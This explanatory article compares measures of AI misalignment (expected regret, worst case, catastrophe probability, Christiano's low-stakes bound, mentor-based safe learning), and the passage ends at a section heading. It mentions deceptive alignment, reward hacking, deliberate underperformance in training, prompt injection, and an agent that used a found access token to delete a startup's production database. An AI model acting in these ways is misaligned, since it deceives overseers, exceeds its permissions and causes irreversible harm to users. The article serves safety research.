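# Measuring AI misalignment when rare failures could be catastrophic: expected regret, worst case, tail risk and catastrophe probability

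## Loss, regret and the shape of an agent's failures

AI misalignment is a gap between what an AI system does and what the people it serves want it to do. Measuring it means putting a number on how much worse off the gap leaves those people. Developers need such numbers to compare systems and decide whether a system is fit for release.

An agent that fails often and mildly is fairly easy to measure, because testers soon see it fail. It is much harder to measure one whose failures are very rare but irreversible. Developers typically train machine-learning systems to do well on average, and the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the standard worry that this can leave the probability of rare, very harmful events largely uncontrolled. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that gives safe advice on almost every project but would be catastrophic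 if it ever suggested an action that caused needless large-scale harm.

Several alternative measures of misalignment all start from a list of an agent's possible losses and the probability of each. Expected regret is the probability-weighted average of these losses, and maximum loss is the largest of them. Value at risk and conditional value at risk, both borrowed from finance, describe the worst few per cent of outcomes. Catastrophe probability is the chance of at least one disaster over a stated period.

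### Principal, policy, loss and regret

The principal is the person or group whose values the AI system ought to serve. The term comes from economics, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies it to the user on whose behalf an AI agent acts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, because designers routinely cannot specify everything the principal cares about, just as people drafting a contract routinely cannot provide for every contingency. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model an agent whose reward covers only some of the things that matter to the principal, and they give conditions under which optimising that reward indefinitely makes the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low.

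A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses its actions. In the formal version that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use, the policy takes the history so far and gives a probability to each available action. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states through which the world passes. Each state carries a reward, a number for how good it is by the principal's values. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) that shrinks later ones:

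return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Loss turns this scale round. It is how much worse an outcome is, by the principal's values, than what a stated reference would have achieved, so a larger loss is worse. Regret is loss against the best available policy, or against some other policy that the analyst names. For an agent that makes T decisions, Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, add up the shortfalls:

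regret = Σ (reward of the best action at step t − reward of the agent's action at step t), for t = 1 to T.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) measure regret against a human mentor, who need not be optimal.

Whether an agent appears to do harm or good depends on the reference it is compared with. Suppose the best policy would earn a return of 100, the world without any agent would earn 60, and the agent earns 80. Its regret against the best policy is 20, but its loss against the world without an agent is −20, meaning that it did good. Marklund and colleagues object to the habit of comparing agents with the optimum because a shortfall from it can be anything from a slightly smaller benefit to ruin. Their dividing line is the expected return when nobody deploys the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below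 that line, so they propose a further threshold to identify catastrophes, which is relevant to measuring the probability of catastrophe.

### A distribution of losses

The same policy will usually produce different losses on different runs, so an agent has a distribution of losses, and any single number is a summary of it. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, that summary is usually the expectation. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) mentions others, including the variance and the probability that the return falls below some threshold. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued that the whole distribution of returns is fundamentally important, whereas earlier researchers had used it only for special purposes such as risk-aware behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*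 (2026) gives the most relevant reason here for looking beyond the expectation, which is that two actions can have the same expected return but very different risks.

Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks. It loses nothing on 90 of them, 2 units on each of nine, and 82 units on one. The total loss is 100 units, so the mean is 1 unit per task, although no task has a loss of 1 unit. A quantile is the loss at a given position in the sorted list of losses. The 95% quantile is the smallest loss that at least 95 of the 100 tasks do not exceed, which is 2 units here. The 50% quantile, or median, is 0. The tail is the high-loss end of the list. The ten worst tasks average 10 units each and account for the entire loss. A tester who saw every task except the worst one would report a mean of about 0.18 units. An agent that lost exactly 1 unit on every task would have the same mean as this one but a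 very different distribution of losses.

Tails also differ in how fast they shrink. If one agent's chance of losing more than x units is e⁻ˣ and another's is 1/x² (for x of 1 or more), their chances of losing more than 10 units are about 0.00005 and 0.01. Raising the threshold to 20 cuts the first agent's chance by a factor of about 22,000 and the second's by a factor of 4. A tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential is called heavy, and a single extreme value from it can dominate a sum or an average.

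The mean loss is infinite if the tail is heavy enough, as when the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x. Liaw and Plaut use such a case in a proof. Their agent observes an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts. Acting earns 1 unit on a perfectly familiar input, and the reward falls in proportion to the input's unfamiliarity, with no lower limit. If unfamiliarity has an infinite mean, every learning algorithm that always acts on its first turn has infinite expected regret from that turn alone. A heavy tail by itself does not have this effect, and they also note that an agent can explore without regard to risk as long as the expected reward of every action stays bounded.

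### Three layers of chance

The probabilities in an AI agent's loss distribution can come from random sampling of its outputs, the situations it encounters, and uncertainty about what the agent or the principal values.

Output sampling is the most literal of these. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and draws from them at random, so the same request can produce many harmless answers and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, a difference between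 the models that a single answer per request would not have shown.

Situations are the requests, tools and surroundings the agent has to deal with. Which situation it meets can be a matter of chance even when its outputs are not random at all. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) isolated this source of chance by making each model's answer to a given prompt deterministic, then estimating how often randomly generated prompts led to runaway length or endless repetition. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. They rightly conclude that such a probability is a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, and they do not treat it as a forecast of how often the behaviour will occur in use.

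Forecasts of that sort need realistic situations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave. They took conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a small factor of the rates measured after release. But for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the training signal instead of doing the job), they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and much less to changes in what users asked. A difference between the situations in which developers train or test an agent and those it meets in use is called distribution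 shift.

Another kind of uncertainty concerns values. Marklund and colleagues treat the designer's true reward function as a random variable. Given enough time, the designer could in principle write down their preferences in full, but they have not done so, and many reward functions remain candidates. The probabilities express the designer's uncertainty rather than the agent's, because the agent's beliefs about the reward are part of what the designer wants to evaluate and can hardly also be the standard for the evaluation. The designer can be similarly uncertain about the agent. The Alignment Research Center discusses deceptive alignment, in which a malign system behaves well during training so that it can do harm later. Good behaviour in a test is then compatible with both an aligned system and a deceptive one.

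Testers can estimate the odds of outputs and situations by counting, but not the odds that the principal holds particular values, because they can't run repeated trials of those. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) draws a similar contrast, using an old distinction between roulette lotteries, whose odds anyone can establish by repeated trials, and horse lotteries, whose odds express somebody's beliefs.

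It also matters whether a source of failure changes from task to task. An agent samples new outputs and meets new situations on every task, while its goals and the principal's mostly stay the same. Suppose each task carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of harm. A million tasks will then cause one harm on average. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent has the wrong goal, and that it would then do harm on every task. The average is the same, but a million tasks will almost certainly cause no harm, and otherwise will cause a million harms.

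"Average" and "worst case" are therefore ambiguous until somebody specifies the layer. For example, an agent might meet a routine situation 99% of the time and an unusual one 1% of the time. Its chance of a harmful response is 0.001 in the routine situation and 0.2 in the unusual one, or 0.00299 overall. Its designers think there is a 90% chance that a harmful response causes the principal a loss of 100 units and a 10% chance that the loss is 1,000, so the average loss per harmful response is 190 units.

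| How the analyst treats the layers | Loss per task |
|---|---|
| Average over outputs, situations and values | 0.57 |
| Worst hypothesis about values, average over outputs and situations | 2.99 |
| Worst situation, average over outputs and values | 38 |
| Worst output, average over situations and values | 190 |
| Worst output, situation and hypothesis together | 1,000 |

Four of these figures could reasonably be called the "worst case", and the largest is more than 300 times the smallest. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a related criticism that most earlier methods guarded against only one of two sources of bad outcomes, randomness in the environment or ignorance of how the environment works.

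### When an error cannot be undone

Some errors also change what is possible afterwards. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Let c be the immediate loss from an error, v the benefit the agent would have produced on each later task, and N the number of tasks remaining. The total loss is c if someone can correct the error, but c + Nv if the error permanently ends the agent's work. With c = 1, v = 1 and N = 9,999, the same error causes a loss of 1 unit in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

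How much harm an agent's mistake does may have little to do with the agent. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for rental businesses. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a single command also deleted the backups, and that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. According to Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing on the blog of the hosting company Railway, the agent had found an access token on the user's machine, and Railway's system carried out the command as it would have for anyone. Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the same deletion through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while a deletion through the programming interface took effect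 at once. The same decision could therefore have been trivial or ruinous, depending on which route the agent used.

Some losses also take longer to recover from than others. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" and not AI. The backup system had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the makers have to edit the season again. The programme lost months of editing, compared with a day or so for PocketOS, but neither loss was permanent in the way a death is.

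Most mathematical theory of learning agents excludes permanent losses by assumption. Theorists assume that the agent returns to its starting state at intervals, that it can get from any state to any other, or that rewards are bounded. The agent can then try everything, because it can always recover from a bad start. Plaut and colleagues use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show what happens without such assumptions. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it may then be unable to reverse the choice. No learning rule can guarantee low regret in this problem without prior knowledge or outside help.

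Permanence also affects how regret is calculated. One convention compares the agent with the reference policy only from the states the agent has reached. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, since all its actions there are equally bad, and it counts as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor from the same state and let each follow its own path, so the regret includes everything the agent has forfeited.

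### Agents A and B

Two imaginary agents illustrate how the measures differ. On each task, agent A loses 1 unit with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Agent B loses 10,000 units with probability one in a million and otherwise nothing. Regret is measured against a policy that never errs, so each loss is also the regret. Losses are independent across tasks, and the randomness comes from the agents' outputs and the situations they face, not from uncertainty about what the principal values. A's errors are recoverable but B's is not, and the 10,000 units include any later benefit that B's error destroys. B's losses are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because B can't lose more than 10,000 units on a task.

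In a test of 1,000 tasks, A will fail about 100 times and B will almost certainly not fail at all. On a service that handles a million tasks a day, B will fail about once a day. A departs from what the principal wants 100,000 times as often as B does, but B's departures are permanent and 10,000 times as large. Which is worse aligned?

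## Expected regret, and when an average is enough

Expected regret takes account of both how often an agent fails and how badly. If the possible outcomes of a task have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … and regrets r₁, r₂, r₃, …, then

expected regret = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

Agent A's expected regret is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units per task, and agent B's is 0.000001 × 10,000 = 0.01. By this measure, B is ten times better aligned than A.

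That ranking depends heavily on the principal valuing B's error at a loss of 10,000 units. At 100,000 units the agents would tie, and at a million B would be ten times worse than A. Testers can count failures, but they can't learn from the count how bad an irreversible one would be. Expected-utility theory supports using an average once someone has assigned the right value to every loss.

Expected regret is convenient because the total for many tasks is the sum of each task's expected regret, even if the tasks are related, and testers can estimate it by averaging the losses they observe. For A, a test of 1,000 tasks would usually give a mean between 0.08 and 0.12. For B, the mean would be 0 in about 999 out of 1,000 such tests and at least 10 in the remaining one, so no test of that size could give a mean close to B's expected regret of 0.01.

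Analysts also differ over what to average. Marklund and colleagues average over the designer's uncertainty about the world and about the designer's own preferences, and over the agents the designer might build. Their measure rates a way of designing agents rather than a single agent. They also review earlier standards, including ε-value alignment, which Brown and others used in 2021. A policy meets this standard if, from every state, its expected return is within ε of the best possible. This is stricter than an overall average, because good performance in common states can't make up for poor performance in unusual ones. But it still averages over what happens after each state. If B's risk is the same in every situation, B passes on each task with ε = 0.01, and A fails.

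### Normalised and capped losses

The units of regret are arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but makes every regret ten times larger. Researchers often remove the units by dividing by the range of values that policies can achieve:

normalised regret = (best value − agent's value) / (best value − worst value)

Regret can be scaled so that the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this scale to judge how far a learned reward function is from the true one. It considers every switch between two policies that the learned function would favour, and takes the largest possible loss in true reward as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The paper proves that this worst loss is small if and only if the two reward functions are close on its family of distance measures. In a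 test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one of these measures had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier measure.

They also proved that EPIC does not limit normalised regret. It does limit regret relative to the size of the rewards, but the rewards can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn similar returns. A designer can make the rewards as large as they like by adding bonuses and penalties that change every policy's return by the same amount, which leaves the gap between the best and worst policies unchanged.

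Normalisation is useful for comparing environments, but it can make a catastrophe look negligible. Take again the case in which the best policy would earn 100, the world without an agent would earn 60, and an agent earns 80. Suppose a second agent destroys what was there and earns 0. If 0 is also the worst achievable value, the two agents have normalised regrets of 0.2 and 1. If a malicious agent could bring the value down to −1,000,000, the same behaviour gives normalised regrets of 0.00002 and 0.0001, so both agents look nearly perfect.

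Marklund and colleagues reject the worst achievable value as a reference for a related reason. It represents a capable agent that is trying to do harm, whereas most fears about misalignment concern an agent that does harm as a side effect. In their example from the building game Minecraft, a designer with a phobia of spiders might think the worst possible city is one where every building looks like a giant spider. An agent that reduced an existing city to random blocks would do far better than that, even though it destroyed everything the designer had built.

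Dividing each agent's expected regret by its own range can also mislead. Suppose A's principal can lose at most 1 unit on a task and B's at most 10,000. Dividing by these ranges gives 0.1 for A and 0.000001 for B. These are the agents' failure rates, and B now looks 100,000 times better than A. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026), which proves a regret bound for utilities between 0 and 1, explains in an appendix that multiplying by the range restores the original scale. A normalised regret of 0.001 is 1 unit if the range is 1,000 units, and a million units if the range is a billion.

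Capping has a similar effect. It treats every loss above some limit as equal to the limit. A cap of 100 units leaves A's expected regret at 0.1 but reduces B's from 0.01 to 0.0001.

Developers have good reasons to cap rewards in training. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) describes experiments on a pendulum robot and a robot arm in which capping part of the penalty reduced the influence of rare high-speed samples. Training then worked much better in cases where the uncapped reward had failed. *LongR* (2026) applies a similar cap to language models. One variant of its training method replaces every reward below −1 with −1, which raised a model's score on questions about long texts from 36.23 to 36.98. The extreme values in these experiments interfered with training but did not represent disasters. If they had, the cap would have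 removed any incentive to prefer a loss of 1 unit to a loss of 10,000.

A yes-or-no record of failure is the most drastic cap. In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and testers usually report only the share of attacks that succeed. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) points out in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* that saving an attacker's note to a private file and giving an outsider access to a sensitive document each count as one success. When Owiredu-Ashley graded the agents' actions by severity, one defence lowered the success rate but slightly increased the number of the most serious outcomes. The study was small and found very few of those outcomes, so it is better evidence that the two measures can conflict than that the defence is harmful.

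### When no single decision matters much

An average is a reasonable guide if no small group of decisions can do much damage. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this idea precise in 2021 with a "low-stakes" condition.

Suppose an AI system makes T decisions in sequence. Each possible output at a given step has an expected total utility for people, assuming an aligned model makes all later decisions. The number ρ (rho) is the largest difference that the choice of output can make to this total at any step. Because the total includes everything that follows, an irreversible error makes ρ large even if its immediate effects are slight.

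Here k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it makes decision t + k. A new kind of error can therefore recur about k times before training corrects it, reducing total utility by about ρk. Christiano wants the system's total utility to fall short of what an aligned model would have achieved by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T.

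The argument that this is achievable starts with an aligned model making all T decisions. The real system then replaces it for the first decision, then for the first two, and so on until the real system makes them all. Each replacement adds at most ρ to the total shortfall, so the total can't exceed ρT. Retraining does better than this. Developers usually train models by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each batch of examples. If the training loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped so that any local minimum is also a global one, a standard theorem limits the total shortfall to order ρ√T when k = 1, and Christiano expects longer delays to work similarly. The average shortfall per decision then shrinks as T grows. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover the systems that matter most here. Christiano thinks a similar limit probably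 holds for them, because the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with it.

Suppose T = 1,000,000, k = 100, and an aligned model would produce about 1 unit of value per decision, or a million units in all. The square root of T is 1,000, so the bound is 100,000 × ρ, leaving out the constant factor.

| Most that one decision can change (ρ) | Bound on total loss | Compared with the million units at stake |
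|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 (agent B's error) | 1 billion | 1,000 times as much |
| 1,000,000 | 100 billion | 100,000 times as much |

Developers can let the system make mistakes and train them away in the top row, but in the bottom row a single decision can destroy everything, and a bound of 100 billion units offers no protection. If the delay k were 1,000 instead of 100, the bound would equal ρT, which is the limit without any retraining.

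Some proposals for showing that an AI system is safe apply only where a small number of mistakes is acceptable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one such safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It relies on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Its central claim is that debate training can limit the proportion of misaligned outputs, and that continued training can maintain the limit after release. The argument also assumes that the model does not deliberately underperform during training.

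The low-stakes condition is attractive partly because it concerns the world and not the inside of the model, so people can bring it closer to being true. A safeguard like the recovery period on Railway's dashboard lowers ρ for every agent that must go through it.

Christiano says that low stakes per decision don't rule out disaster. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. An AI system could still do enormous harm there if people did not understand what it was doing, because the situation could deteriorate gradually. With ρ = 1 and k = 10, no decision can affect more than a millionth of what is at stake, and the bound is 10,000 units, or 1%. But that bound holds only if the training signal correctly identifies bad outputs. If overseers approve of the bad outputs, retraining reinforces them, and the loss can reach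 ρT, the full million units.

### How small risks accumulate

Agent B is far outside the low-stakes condition. For an agent like this, the average is less informative than the probability that the error ever happens.

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe on one task. The agent gets through that task safely with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, it gets through n of them safely with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

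chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small this is very close to 1 − e⁻ᵖⁿ. For B, p is 0.000001.

| Tasks | Chance that B has caused a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

B's expected regret is 0.01 units per task in every row. After a million tasks the expected number of catastrophes is 1, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, because some runs contain several and others contain none. To keep that chance below 1%, p would have to be below about one in 100 million for a million tasks, or about one in a billion for 10 million tasks.

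The formula holds only if each task carries its own separate risk, so it does not apply to the chance that an agent has had the wrong goal all along.

If a catastrophe can happen only once, the average regret per task can fall even as the catastrophe becomes more likely. Suppose B can cause only one catastrophe, with a fixed loss of 10,000 units. Over 10 million tasks, B is almost certain to cause it, and the expected regret is about 0.001 units per task. Over 100 million tasks, the catastrophe is even more certain, but the expected regret falls to about 0.0001 units per task because the same loss is spread over more tasks.

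### Multiplying chances instead of adding losses

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built this accumulation into the agent's objective. At each step their agent receives an input, then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs:

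μ₁ × μ₂ × μ₃ × … × μ_T

By the chain rule of probability, this product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on all T steps. The steps need not be independent, because each payoff is conditional on the earlier steps. Adding the payoffs instead can be misleading. An agent with a payoff of 0.99 on each of 100 steps has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while an agent with 99 payoffs of 1 and one of 0 has no chance, even though both average 0.99.

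Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in reality people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so the agent can learn only by asking the mentor.

The usual goal in learning theory is sublinear regret. Total regret may grow without limit, but it must grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average per step goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues require subconstant regret, where the total itself goes to zero. The table shows why this matters by comparing three agents, whose risk per step depends on the length of the run, with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe.

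| Agent's risk per step | Sum of the risks over T steps | Chance of catastrophe, T = 10,000 | Chance of catastrophe, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | √T (sublinear) | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1/T | 1 (constant) | 63% | 63% |
| 1/(T√T) | 1/√T (subconstant) | 1% | 0.1% |

The average risk per step goes to zero for all three agents, but only the last becomes safe. Its total risk can't shrink during a run, but the total is smaller for longer runs because the designer, knowing the length in advance, makes the agent more cautious from the start.

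### What a mentor makes possible

An agent could avoid all extra risk by asking the mentor at every step, but then it would be useless without the mentor. Plaut and colleagues therefore also require the number of questions to be sublinear, so that the agent asks less and less often. They prove that no algorithm can, in general, meet both requirements. If the number of questions is sublinear, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in that case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

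The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer about one section doesn't help with the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections receive no question, and the agent has to guess there. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. If a wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, which the proof's assumptions allow, the risks add up to about 11 and the agent's chance of survival is roughly one in 77,000.

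This result holds even under the main assumption of the paper, which they call local generalisation. An action that the mentor would take in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar situation. In symbols, if π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. The assumption rules out situations that look almost identical but where a safe action in one is deadly in the other. It does not prevent many small risks from adding up, as they do in the proof.

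Success also requires assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A common measure of simplicity is VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of choices. The class in the impossibility proof has infinite VC dimension. If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs do not concentrate too heavily on particular points, an algorithm can achieve subconstant regret while asking a sublinear number of questions. A stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension, is enough even if an adversary picks the inputs.

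The algorithm gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor so far, and occasionally asks the mentor a question at random to keep the weights up to date. This limits how often it makes a mistake. It also asks for help when it is about to take an action that the mentor has never taken on a similar enough input. This limits the harm from each mistake, because any wrong action it takes is one the mentor chose in a similar situation. For example, 1,000 mistakes that each add a risk of at most one in a million add at most 0.001 in total. The same method gives subconstant regret for the ordinary sum of payoffs.

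An agent that only avoids catastrophe may be useless, since doing nothing is often the safest choice. Plaut and colleagues extended the result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* to agents that also have to earn rewards, in worlds where some changes are permanent. They split the agent's regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states it does reach. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a single mistake in a run of T steps can lose almost T units of reward, because the agent may be stuck in a bad state for the rest of the run. If the agent's total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R, with payoffs added instead of multiplied, then its total regret in rewards is at most (T + 1) × R.

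This is why subconstant regret is worth pursuing. If R grew, even slowly, multiplying it by T + 1 would give a number larger than everything at stake. Because R goes to zero, the average regret per step does too. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the algorithm has no earlier experience to rely on, so it asks the mentor first and can learn about Hell without ever going there.

### How realistic the assumptions are

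The guarantees are relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent can match them perfectly and still cause one. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses where no such mentor exists. That condition is hard to meet for AI systems that do things no human expert can do well, because nobody could reliably show the system the safe action.

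The theory is also weak for complicated inputs. If describing a situation takes n dimensions, the original theorem gives regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) over T steps, with a number of questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With one dimension and a million steps, these are 0.01 and 100,000. With ten dimensions they are about 0.52 and 720,000, so the agent asks on most steps and still has little protection. Halving the regret in ten dimensions would take a run about two million times longer. The later result for irreversible worlds has the same weakness, and Plaut and colleagues describe its bounds as only barely sublinear when n is large. They suggest that giving the agent existing data at the start could help considerably, because it would not have to ask about every kind of situation.

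Local generalisation depends on how one measures similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to represent the two spots as dissimilar. The agent doesn't need that description, but it does need to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar in the relevant way, and the theorem assumes perfect recognition. Reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem. The PocketOS deletion shows how hard it could be, since the requests for reversible and irreversible deletion of the database were the same in most respects.

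Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents running on Claude models, using Claude to classify them. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human involved, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The second figure is reassuring about typical use, particularly because it counts actions such as emailing a customer as irreversible. But it is of little help in deciding whether the low-stakes condition holds, because ρ depends on the worst single action, not on how common irreversible actions are. Anthropic also notes that these averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

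People were also involved in a smaller share of actions on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), even though their involvement might matter most on complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and experienced users may prefer to let the agent work and interrupt it if something goes wrong. That approach is fine for errors that people can reverse, but much less useful for an action that does all its damage at once.

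However, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The theory calls for roughly this behaviour, but Claude Code mostly stopped for other reasons. It offered the user a choice of approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval before acting in only 11%. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

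The mathematics assumes that the agent follows the algorithm and asks for help when it should, but a misaligned agent might not. *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that developers can't safely test this directly in the case that matters most, because the test would have to give the AI system a real opportunity to take control. An average is tolerable in low-stakes work because developers can retrain the system after a mistake. They could no longer do that if the system took control.

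## Maximum loss and minimax regret

Maximum loss is the largest loss that an agent could cause over a stated set of situations, outputs or hypotheses. If the set contains everything that agents A and B might do on a task, A's maximum loss is 1 unit and B's is 10,000. By this measure A looks far better aligned, although B had the lower expected regret. Maximum loss does not depend on how likely the loss is, so B's would still be 10,000 units if its error were a thousand times rarer, or if B made it on every second task.

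Leaving out probabilities is a weakness when somebody can estimate them, but an advantage when nobody can, as with the principal's values or the situations an agent will face years after its release.

### Three rules that choose three policies

Maximum loss, like average loss, depends on the reference against which loss is measured. If the reference is the same amount of value in every situation, the policy with the smallest maximum loss is the one whose lowest value is highest. Decision theorists call this rule maximin value. If the reference is instead the best available policy in each situation, choosing the policy with the smallest maximum loss is minimax regret, an idea that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951.

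The two rules can lead to different choices, and either choice can differ from the one with the best average. Suppose an agent's designers must choose one of three policies. They expect 90% of its tasks to be routine and 10% to be hard, and the agent can't tell which kind it is facing. A value of 0 means the principal is as well off as they would be without the agent.

| Policy | Value on a routine task | Value on a hard task | Average value | Lowest value | Largest regret |
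|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 10 | 19 | 10 | 80 |
| Balanced | 70 | 5 | 63.5 | 5 | 30 |
| Bold | 100 | −60 | 84 | −60 | 70 |

The best achievable values are 100 on a routine task and 10 on a hard one, so the balanced policy has regrets of 30 and 5. The bold policy has the highest average, the cautious policy has the highest minimum, and the balanced policy has the smallest maximum regret.

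The cautious policy earns 50 units less than the balanced one on routine tasks and only 5 more on hard ones, but maximin value doesn't count the 50 units. Minimax regret does count missed benefits, but in the same way as harm. The cautious policy has the largest regret of the three, even though it never leaves the principal worse off than having no agent, while the bold one leaves the principal 60 units worse off on every hard task. Anyone mainly concerned about catastrophe could reasonably object to that ranking, much as Marklund and colleagues object to comparing agents with the optimum.

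The result can also depend on policies that nobody would choose. Suppose a fourth policy would lose 100 units on routine tasks and gain 100 on hard ones. It does very badly under all three rules, but it raises the best achievable value on hard tasks from 10 to 100. The largest regrets of the balanced and cautious policies become 95 and 90, so the cautious policy becomes the minimax regret choice. This is a problem for AI because developers rarely have a full list of the policies that a system could follow.

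### The worst output is much the same for every language model

A language model scores each token (a word or part of a word), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) points out that, in an older type of model, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero at every position. The same is true of newer models that use softmax. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text of finite length has some chance of appearing.

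Suppose the worst possible text is 100 tokens long. A model that gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.9 produces the text about once in 38,000 attempts. If another model gives each token a probability of 0.001, the chance is 10⁻³⁰⁰, and the text will never appear in practice. Both models have the same maximum loss. Repeated sampling like that of Angell and colleagues can distinguish such models, but it does so by measuring probabilities, which don't affect maximum loss.

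Operators can make some texts impossible by excluding the least likely tokens before sampling, but the excluded tokens depend on the prompt, which an attacker can choose. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves within a theoretical framework that, for any behaviour a model has a finite chance of showing, some prompt can trigger it, so making the behaviour rarer does not make the model safe from attack.

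A more useful approach is to average over outputs and take the maximum only over situations or hypotheses. For agent B, the result then depends on how its risk is spread across situations. If the risk is the same in every situation, the maximum equals B's overall expected regret of 0.01 units. If B always fails in one situation that makes up a millionth of its tasks, and never fails elsewhere, the maximum is 10,000 units, although the overall expected regret is still 0.01.

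### A mouse that learns the wrong goal

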